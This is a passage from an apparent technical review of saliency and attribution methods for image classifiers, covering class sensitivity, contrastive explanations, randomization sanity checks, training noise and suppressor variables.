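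Adding $10x_2$ to both scores in the two-pixel network raises them from 6 and 2 to 16 and 12, but class A keeps its probability of 0.98. The gradients change from (2, 0) and (0, 2) to (2, 10) and (0, 12), while the difference between them stays at (2, −2). Both maps now give most of the weight to the second pixel, so a reader would conclude that the two classes depend on much the same thing.

Rearranging the softmax formula shows where the shared part sits:

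$$\nabla S_c = \nabla \log P_c + \nabla \log \sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The second term is the same for every class, and it contains everything that $g$ adds. An unmodified network also has such a term, and if it is large, the gradient maps for all classes will look alike.

Srinivas and Fleuret call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own." To explain why gradient maps of ordinary networks still often look sensible, they hypothesize that a logit also roughly measures how typical the image is of its class, and that its gradient reflects this. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a training term that brings this implied measure closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and did better in tests of explanatory power, while training in the opposite direction made them worse. In one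 configuration, the extra term reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. So a clear gradient map for "dog" may partly describe what images of dogs look like in general rather than what made the network answer "dog".

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a full-sized network, a VGG19 deliberately altered to produce it. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original, but heat maps computed from its logits highlight the upper left corner of the image whatever the class. Heat maps computed from its probabilities are unchanged. This manipulation doesn't show how large the shared part is in ordinary networks. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with matching outputs and very different logit gradients.

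Switching to probabilities does not fully solve the problem either, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, while those in the Integrated Gradients family tended to do better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied.

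### Comparing the top two classes

Most image collections used to test these methods have one main object per photograph. Sixt and colleagues suggest this is one reason so few people noticed that maps for different classes can look alike, since people have little reason to check the map for "dog" when the map for "cat" covers the cat.

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether maps for different classes highlight different pixels. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's most probable class and another for its second most probable class, then measured how much the top 5% of pixels in each map overlapped. Two unrelated maps would share about 5% of these pixels. Williamson and colleagues used a much more lenient standard, requiring only that the median overlap be below 50%. They checked this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests whether values tend to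 fall on one side of a threshold.

They applied this to Grad-CAM and four related methods, on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those it classified correctly. In the table of p-values, a value below 0.05 means the overlap was significantly under 50%, and a value near 1 means it was mostly above 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
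|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | <0.0001 | 1 | <0.0001 |
| ScoreCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 20 combinations passed, five of them on DenseNet. A likely cause of the failures is that Grad-CAM builds the map for every class from the same feature maps. If the active features are all on the one object in the photograph, most ways of weighting them will produce a bright area on that object. Rank-one convergence cannot be the cause, since none of these methods propagates relevance back through a long chain of positive-only rules.

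DenseNet's good result depended on which layer Williamson and colleagues used to compute the maps. It came from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels (feature maps) were active for an average class. At the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where about 1,050 were active, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM and LayerCAM all got p-values of 1, and only ScoreCAM still passed. The researchers conclude that the sparse layer is the better choice for computing maps. But in DenseNet-201, that last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels the classifier receives, so a map made there leaves out most of the classifier's input.

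They also report DenseNet results on CIFAR-100. They retrained the network from five random starting points, and every method passed each time. So the DenseNet result does not depend on a lucky training run, but the evidence for the failures in the table comes only from ImageNet.

### Putting several classes in one image

The top two classes for a photograph are often candidate labels for the same object, such as two breeds of dog, so overlapping maps may be right. An image with objects of different classes in different places is a better test of whether the maps depend on the class.

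In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of four photographs from four different classes, a design that Böhle and others had introduced the year before. They used only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 99% on their own. A map for one of the four classes should then put its positive scores in that class's quarter of the grid. The localisation score for quarter $i$ is the fraction of the positive attribution $A^+$ that falls there:

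$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread map scores 0.25.

At the pixel level, the gradient-based methods did badly on both networks tested, VGG11 and ResNet18. Positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from explaining only the last part of the network, which is an easier task. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input localised about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to that same last layer.

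Blurring the pixel maps also helped a great deal. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with a wide blur beat Grad-CAM while still explaining the whole network. The unblurred map already contained the class information, but noise obscured it until averaging neighbouring pixels cancelled the noise. For Gradient×Input, blurring worked on VGG11 but not on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation was the cause, because it recentres activations around zero and so mixes up the signs of the contributions. Blurring also failed to help a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation.

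Scores outside the right quarter are not always errors. In one grid, two of the photographs showed dogs of different breeds. Covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, because the breeds share features and the network could use both dogs. Rao and colleagues say that many of the apparent failures in this test may highlight features the network uses.

A stricter version of the test lets each class score draw only on its own quarter of the image, with all other connections cut. Any relevance a map assigns to another quarter is then certainly wrong. When the same class appeared in two opposite corners, Grad-CAM and most of its relatives marked both, even though only one could affect the output. The gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. These included Guided Backpropagation, which hardly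 responds to the choice of class. The stricter test therefore catches maps that mark unconnected regions, but a method can pass it without being sensitive to the class.

### When similar maps are correct

Defenders of saliency methods can argue that similar maps are sometimes correct. A classifier computes one set of features for all classes and combines them with different weights for each class only in the last layer. A network that detects fur, ears and a muzzle will use all three for every breed of dog and for wolves as well. The maps for "husky" and "wolf" should therefore overlap, because the same pixels raise both scores.

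The results of Williamson and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They blanked out the top 5% of pixels in each method's map and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. (Srinivas and Fleuret recommend probabilities over logits for such tests because of the shift problem.) On VGG-19, LayerCAM failed the class sensitivity test with a p-value of 1, yet blanking out its top pixels caused the largest average drop of any method they compared, 15 percentage points. The pixels that the maps for the two classes shared were evidently important to the network.

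Two classes can share features and still have different correct maps. In the two-pixel network, A and B both use both hidden units, yet their correct maps have no pixel in common. The classes differ in whether each unit counts for or against them, and positive-only rules discard this sign. Overlap between two maps is therefore a reason to suspect the method that produced them, but it can't show whether the method is wrong unless the test also controls which pixels the network can use.

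### Explaining one class against another

If maps look alike because the classes share evidence, one solution is to remove the shared evidence. A contrastive explanation shows why the network favours one output over a named alternative, such as "husky" over "wolf", and can be computed in several ways.

**Logit differences.** The simplest is to explain the difference between two logits instead of either one:

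$$S_A - S_B = \log \frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

The difference between the two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so adding the same function to every logit doesn't change it. In the two-pixel network, the gradient of the difference is (2, −2) with or without the added $10x_2$. Gradient×Input gives (6, −2), which means the first pixel favours A and the second favours B. The two values sum to 4, the difference between the scores.

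The map shows the evidence for A over B and leaves out everything that supports the two equally. It also merges evidence for B with evidence against A. The second pixel scores −2 because it raises B's logit, but it would score the same if it lowered A's by the same amount instead. The map changes with the choice of B, too. A map for "dog" against "wolf" might highlight a collar, while one for "dog" against "sofa" might cover the whole animal.

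The gradient of a log-probability is a relative of this. It compares a class with the average of all classes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

This approach doesn't require choosing an alternative class, but when the network is confident, the class itself makes up almost all of the average, so subtracting the average leaves little. For class A in the example, the result is about (0.04, −0.04).

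**Contrastive Excitation Backprop.** Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced Excitation Backprop in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It treats the backward pass as a random walk that starts at the chosen output and steps down one layer at a time. From each unit, the walk moves to a unit below with a probability proportional to the lower unit's activation times the connecting weight, and it never follows a negative weight. Behind a ReLU, where activations are never negative, the α1β0 rule divides relevance in the same proportions. The map shows how likely the walk is to pass through each location, and it has the same weakness as an α1β0 map. In an image with a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra.

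Zhang and colleagues corrected this with an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose weights are those of the elephant output with the signs reversed. They subtract the map for "non-elephant" from the map for "elephant" and set negative results to zero. Only the top layer differs between the two walks, so a single backward pass is enough:

$$C - \bar{C} = P_0\,(P_1 - \bar{P}_1)\,P_2 \cdots P_{n-1}$$

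$P_0$ marks the chosen output, and $P_1$ and $\bar{P}_1$ hold the top layer's step probabilities for the original and the negated weights. The remaining matrices belong to the layers below. The map keeps only the locations that lead more to features that count for the class than to features that count against it. Its values are differences between probabilities, so it does not divide the class score among locations.

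**Contrastive LRP.** Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, made a similar change to LRP. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) gives the formula as

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

where $R$ is the ordinary map and $R_{\text{dual}}$ is a map for the opposite of the class. In one version, the opposite is all the other classes together, with the target's score divided equally among them. The map then answers "which pixels matter more to this class than to the rest?" It drops the shared evidence, the evidence against the class, and completeness.

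For the two-pixel network, these methods give the following results:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | (6, 0) | (0, 2) |
| α1β0 rule | (5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | (0.83, 0.17) | (0, 0.25) |
| Contrastive LRP with the α1β0 rule | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.17) |
| Gradient×Input on the logit difference | (6, −2) | (−6, 2) |

Both corrections move B's map to the second pixel, where it belongs. The original map for A distributed a relevance of 6, but only 0.5 is left to display after the subtraction in contrastive LRP.

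That becomes a serious problem in deep networks. Sixt and colleagues argue that neither correction removes the cause, since all the layers below the top one still use the positive-only rule. If the two maps are nearly identical, the difference between them is small. For the cat and the spaniel on VGG-16, the contrastive map is essentially that small difference, stretched to the full range of brightness. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adds a worked example in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the input that mattered, and contrastive LRP assigns relevance to a different input.

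A contrastive method isn't better just because its maps differ between classes. With two classes, no pixel can be positive in both $\max(0, R_A - R_B)$ and $\max(0, R_B - R_A)$, so the two contrastive maps would not overlap even if the original maps, $R_A$ and $R_B$, were meaningless.

**CASE.** Williamson and colleagues' own method, CASE, works within the Grad-CAM family. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, computes their gradients at a convolutional layer, and averages them to get $\bar{\gamma}$. It then removes from the target's gradient $\gamma$ whatever points in that direction:

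$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\|\bar{\gamma}\|^2 + \epsilon}\,\bar{\gamma}$$

Multiplying the result by the activations, summing over the channels and applying a ReLU gives the map. It shows the support for this class that its usual competitors don't share.

CASE removes more than a subtraction would. Suppose every feature that raises the rival classes' scores raises the target's score twice as much. A logit difference would keep half of the target's gradient, but CASE would remove all of it and produce a blank map. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found none where the remaining gradient was close to zero.

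CASE had an overlap significantly below 50% on all four networks (p < 0.0001). Like the other contrastive methods, it was built to reduce overlap, so the test that blanks out pixels is better evidence of whether its maps are right. In that test, CASE did not differ significantly from any of the five older methods on DenseNet and ResNet, and it beat AblationCAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt. On VGG, blanking out the pixels it highlighted lowered the probability by 13 points, compared with 15 for both LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but their table gives Grad-CAM++ a smaller drop of 10 points. They did not compare CASE with contrastive LRP, and they tested only convolutional networks.

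CASE still starts from individual logits, so the shift problem applies to it too. CASE works at a convolutional layer, but the pixel gradients of the two-pixel network are enough to show the problem. The original gradients, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are at right angles, so the projection leaves B's gradient at (0, 2). Adding $10x_2$ to both scores doesn't change the network's predictions, but the same formula now turns B's gradient into about (−2.3, 0.5). The second pixel now matters less than the first, although it was the only one that mattered before.

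## Whether the map changes when the trained task changes

Training a network for another task changes the weights in every layer, whereas choosing another class changes only the start of the backward pass. A map that depends on the network is therefore much more likely to change with the task than with the class. To test the effect of the trained task, researchers keep the image fixed and compare the maps of two or more networks.

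### Random weights and shuffled labels

The simplest comparison is between a trained network and one that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the class scores back towards the image. They recomputed the map after each step and compared it with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged.

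The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count this as a pass. Guided Backpropagation did not change even when every weight was random, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. (Positive-only rules can fail this test through rank-one convergence, which hides changes in the top layers.)

Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The researchers measured the similarity between maps with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order in both maps and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

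The difference arises because both methods multiply by the image. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. A trained network has the gradient (3, −2, 1, 1) and a random one has (−1, 4, −2, −3). Gradient×Input gives (0, 0, 0.5, 1) for the first and (0, 0, −1, −3) for the second. The nonzero values have opposite signs, but a display of absolute values ranks the pixels identically, because black pixels get zero from any network.

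Whether a method passes also depends on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to their originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps did, although only Grad-CAM is considered to have passed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained small networks on shuffled labels, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a similar collection of clothing pictures. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Their gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Many signs changed in the Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input maps, but the digit remained easy to see.

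An untrained network can produce outlines, so a recognisable outline in a saliency map is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues showed why by analysing a network that slides one random 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The slope of the output at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights belonging to whichever of the nine nearby units are on. The same units are on throughout a uniform area, so the slope is constant there and changes only where the pattern of active units changes, as it does at an edge.

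### Whether the test images decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures come from the choice of test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because it is the only thing there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the answer. Even a perfect saliency method would then highlight the digit for both networks.

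They describe this as confounding. The task determines which images appear in the test and also what the trained network has learned, so the effect of training on the map gets mixed up with the effect of the images. Their remedy is to compare the trained and random networks over several tasks to which the same image could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x;\theta_t) - E(x;\theta')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

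Here $E$ is the map, $\theta_t$ the weights after training on task $t$, and $\theta'$ random weights.

In one experiment, each MNIST digit appeared with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network was trained to name the addition and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another experiment, a network was trained on pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, to name only the one that belonged to a particular group of classes. After training, the map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photographs.

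Guided Backpropagation maps can therefore change with the trained task, even though they barely change with the chosen class. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, reported no similarity scores and tested only two methods. Their experiments also don't help with explaining an ordinary photograph with one central object, where a Guided Backpropagation map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

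### One set of images with two sets of labels

Yang and Kim's object and scene networks allow the same kind of comparison on photographs, with scores instead of visual judgements. They fine-tuned both from the same ImageNet ResNet-50. Only the object network depends on the pasted object, so the object's relevance should be lower in the scene network.

Yang and Kim rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, kept only positive relevance, and averaged it over the object's pixels and then over the correctly classified images. If $G$ is this average, $f_o$ the object network and $f_s$ the scene network, the model contrast score is

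$$\text{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

Across 10,000 images, Grad-CAM scored highest among the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. TCAV, which scores a concept such as "dog" instead of individual pixels, did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

They then varied how useful an object was for classifying scenes. They pasted dogs into every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene network on each version. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in seven or more of the ten classes, removing them changed accuracy by no more than two points. The relevance Grad-CAM assigned to the dog fell closely in line with this shrinking effect on accuracy. The other saliency methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges throughout.

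Two further scores use one network at a time. The input dependence rate is the percentage of images in which the scene network's map gives a region less relevance when an object is pasted there than when the original scenery is left in place. The scene network does slightly better without the objects, so the rate should be high. Random regions give about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the highest rates.

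To measure the input independence rate, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to the image barely changed the network's logits. They then checked whether the region's relevance changed by less than 10%. In over 80% of images, most methods gave the dog much more relevance than the scenery it covered. Only Grad-CAM and the plain gradient avoided this.

The plain gradient thus did well on two scores and badly on the model contrast score. Part of the reason may be that this score measures the absolute drop in the object's average relevance between the networks. If one method's average falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and another's falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the first scores 0.4 and the second only 0.08, although its relevance fell by a larger proportion. Speckled gradient maps have a few very bright pixels and low averages, which limits the score they can reach.

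Yang and Kim found it hard to rank the methods by looking at their maps. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) reused Yang and Kim's images and judged most methods' maps reasonable by visual inspection, a much easier standard to meet.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, argue that a scene network can ignore a pasted object even if it is a useful clue, because the background already identifies the scene. This objection applies to the dog series, where the drop from 97% to 78% shows that the network used the dog to some extent, but not how much relevance the dog should get. The objection applies less to the main comparison, where removing the objects reduced one network to chance and did not harm the other.

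### Networks whose reasoning is known

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by making everything except one added feature useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and replaced the labels with coin flips. They altered the images labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting its colours. A network that ignores the alteration cannot average more than 50% accuracy on new images. Of 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have relied almost entirely on the altered region.

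Nearly all the relevance should then fall inside a ground-truth mask covering that region, but none of the five methods did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution from the effect of hiding combinations of features. It placed 69% of its relevance inside the masks, which covered 40% of the image on average, so an even spread would have placed 40% there. The other methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding parts of the image.

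Zhou and colleagues also made maps at intermediate stages of training. As accuracy rises, the network must be relying more on the alteration, so relevance should move into the mask. This happened clearly only for SHAP with watermarks, and the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of saliency method and alteration.

SHAP and the other methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A network can use either, since a corner without a watermark also indicates the label. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole area where an alteration could have appeared, even in images without one.

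These networks all used a single clue. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested rules that combine several. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of black images of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain a letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box in random places. They trained networks on seven labelling rules and checked the accuracy on every combination of objects, to confirm that the networks had learned the intended rule. The rules make different objects relevant in the same image:

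| Rule | Relevant objects in an image with a B and both boxes |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 if the large box is present | Large box |
| Answer 1 for B and 0 for A | Letter |
| Answer 1 if both boxes are present | Both boxes |
| With a small box, the large box decides; otherwise the letter does | Both boxes |
| With a large box, the small box decides; otherwise the letter does | Both boxes |
| With a small box, the letter decides; otherwise the large box does | Small box and letter |
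| With a large box, the letter decides; otherwise the small box does | Large box and letter |

Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its relevance was on the relevant objects. Under the first two rules, most methods met this standard on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image lowered the share of relevance on the relevant object for every method.

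Under the other five rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached one half on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. In most combinations of objects, the maps assigned more relevance to the irrelevant objects than to the relevant ones. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, highlighted nearly every object for all seven networks. The large box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. A reader could not have told from these maps which rule each network followed.

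The plain gradient did badly here but well on two of Yang and Kim's scores. The black background probably contributes, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels zero relevance, while the gradient can spread relevance over them. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case result was far below one half, even under the simple rules.

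### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied the plain gradient in networks that use one part of an image and ignore another. Each of their BlockMNIST images has a handwritten digit in one block, which can be in either position, and a square pattern that carries no information about the answer in the other. The gradients of ordinary networks consistently highlighted both blocks.

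Adversarial training removed the problem, and the networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit. This method trains a network on images with small changes chosen to cause as much error as possible, so that it learns to resist those changes.

The cause seems to be that the digit's position varies. An ordinary network must be able to read a digit in either block, so a small change to the empty block can still affect its score. In BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit. In the first version, the gradient still accurately measured the network's sensitivity, but it was a poor guide to which block contained the digit, because a network can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the digit in a given image.

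Shah and colleagues found the same contrast on four image classification benchmarks. The gradients of adversarially trained networks picked out the useful pixels, while those of ordinary networks often did not. Kim and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training helps the gradient and SmoothGrad under SMERF's simple rules, but every method still performed worse under the complex rules.

### Similar maps for related tasks

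Evidence so far suggests that maps often don't show differences between tasks, but that they can contain a lot of information about the task when averaged over many images. *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used 20 networks from Taskonomy, an earlier project that trained networks for tasks such as estimating depth, detecting edges and naming the scene. Taskonomy also measured how well the features learned for each task could be reused for the others.

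Song and colleagues fed about 1,000 images to all 20 networks and compared the maps by cosine similarity. The networks fell into groups for two-dimensional, three-dimensional, geometric and semantic tasks, much as they had in Taskonomy. For each task, Song and colleagues then picked the three other tasks with the most similar maps. With the ε rule of LRP and photographs from the COCO collection, about 85% of these picks were among the five tasks whose features Taskonomy had found most useful. Picking at random would give about 26%. Gradient×Input also did well, and the plain gradient did worse.

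Each Taskonomy network has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. Song and colleagues made a map for every feature the encoder produced and averaged the maps, so the maps did not explain the networks' answers. Their result shows that the maps reflect which features a network has learned, but not that any single map marks the evidence for a particular answer.

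Architecture also affects the maps. Among 18 other networks, a ResNet-50's maps were closer to those of two deeper ResNets than to those of a VGG or Inception network trained for the same classification task. The Taskonomy encoders all have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the groups among them.

### Training the same task twice

Two networks can have different saliency maps even if they share a task, an architecture and a set of training images. Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so each run ends with different weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured the effect on the maps in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies had nearly the same accuracy, from 87.4% to 89.1%.

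For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over all copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and divided the size of one by the size of the other:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that varies between runs is larger than the part they share. The ratio can be converted into the similarity to expect between two runs. If the variation is independent from run to run, the cosine similarity of two maps is roughly

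$$\frac{\text{SNR}^2}{1 + \text{SNR}^2}$$

The table gives the measured ratios for ResNet-18 on Imagenette and the similarities that follow from this formula.

| Method | SNR | Approximate cosine similarity of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
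| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

To show that the trained task affects the maps, the similarity between tasks has to be clearly lower than the similarity between repeated runs of one task. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.26 between the gradient maps of an object network and a scene network would not be evidence of an effect, since the maps of two object networks would differ as much.

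Grad-CAM's lead warrants some caution. Its maps normally contain no negative values, so any two of them tend to overlap. A method that assigned every position a random number between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7 regardless of the image or network. Grad-CAM's ratio also varied with the network and was only 0.82 for VGG19 on the small CIFAR-10 photographs.

Most of the variation arises because the training runs arrive at different functions, not because of computational error. Woerl and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from networks relying on different features of the same class. Random initial weights are only part of the cause, since giving all copies the same ones raised the gradient's ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. In their experiments on images of clothing, variation decreased with network width and increased with depth.

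This variation makes some of the earlier results harder to interpret. The plain gradient passes the randomisation test because its map changes when the weights do, but the map would also change considerably if someone retrained the network on the same task. Passing therefore doesn't show that the map reflects what the network was trained to do. Yang and Kim averaged over thousands of images, which removes much of the random variation between pixels, but they compared only one object network with one scene network. This problem affects the results of Zhou and colleagues less because they come from many separately trained networks.

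Averaging the maps from several training runs reduces the variation. With 30 runs, the ratio rises by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging to researchers who want to learn which features of the data predict an outcome. Averaging is less useful to an auditor, who has to explain the one network in use.

Woerl and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers, which process an image through attention layers, to future work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer randomisation on HiT, a transformer designed to make each patch's contribution easier to separate. The maps before and after randomisation had a low rank correlation but a higher Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. HiT's maps depend on its special design, so this result is weak evidence about gradient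 maps of ordinary transformers. The test also compared trained weights with random ones, so it did not measure how much the maps would differ between two transformers trained on the same task.

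## Why features that carry no information about the answer get highlighted

A network may need an uninformative feature to correct for noise in another one. Tests of saliency methods usually count relevance on uninformative features as an error, but the map is less clearly wrong when the network uses the feature for this correction.

### Features that help by cancelling noise

Suppose a model has to estimate a number $z$ from two inputs. The first is $z$ plus some noise $n$, and the second is the noise alone:

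$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The noise is independent of $z$, so $x_2$ alone carries no information about $z$. The best model still uses both inputs, because computing $x_1 - x_2$ removes the noise and leaves $z$. If $z = 1$ and $n = 5$, the inputs are 6 and 5, and Gradient×Input gives them scores of 6 and −5, so $x_2$ gets almost as much relevance as $x_1$ in absolute value.

A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the answer on its own but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model would still need the patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting, weather or an object in front of the one to be named could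 be suppressors in photographs. A model naming the colour of the ball on the beach might use the sand to correct for an orange sunset, although the sand alone carries no information about the ball.

A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, only $x_1$ contains the signal, and the two inputs contain noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

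$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.2$, the suppressor's weight is four times as large as the other weight. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) explains why this happens in general. A linear model's weights mainly cancel the distracting part of the input, so they don't point in the direction of the signal.

For linear models, the plain gradient is the list of weights, so it too gives relevance to suppressors. According to Haufe and colleagues' summary of earlier proofs, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP also give relevance to suppressors.

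### Whether a suppressor should count as relevant

Haufe and colleagues think these methods fail at what people want from them. They require a statistical association property, meaning that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the target, the true answer the model is trained to predict. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance this way and found that many popular methods did poorly by that standard.

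One argument against highlighting such features is based on how people use the maps. For example, an auditor might find that a hiring model's explanation assigns relevance to an applicant's sex. The model might be using sex to predict job performance, or it might be removing the influence of sex from other features. The relevance score doesn't distinguish between these uses, even though the first could be discrimination and the second could prevent it.

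The map describes the model correctly. If $x_2$ rises from 5 to 6 while $x_1$ stays at 6, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the function does depend on $x_2$. But Haufe and colleagues point out that such a change wouldn't happen in the world that produced the data. If the noise rises from 5 to 6, both inputs rise, and the output stays at 1. A gradient map measures only how the output responds when one input changes and the other stays fixed.

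SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from economics that averages over feature orderings. The calculation hides some features and fills them in, either with values chosen without regard to the visible features or with values that usually accompany them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the application. One option worked better in their credit risk example and the other in their biology example. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider only the first option correct.

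Neither option gives the suppressor zero relevance. Suppose $z$ and $n$ are both normally distributed around 0 with the same spread. Ignoring the visible features gives 6 and −5 again. The other option works as follows:

- Seeing only $x_1 = 6$, one would expect an output of 3, since on average half of $x_1$ is noise.
- Seeing only $x_2 = 5$, one would expect 0.
- Seeing both gives the actual output, 1.

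If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 3 and $x_2$ gets −2. If $x_2$ comes first, it gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1. The averages are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so the suppressor $x_2$ still has relevance.

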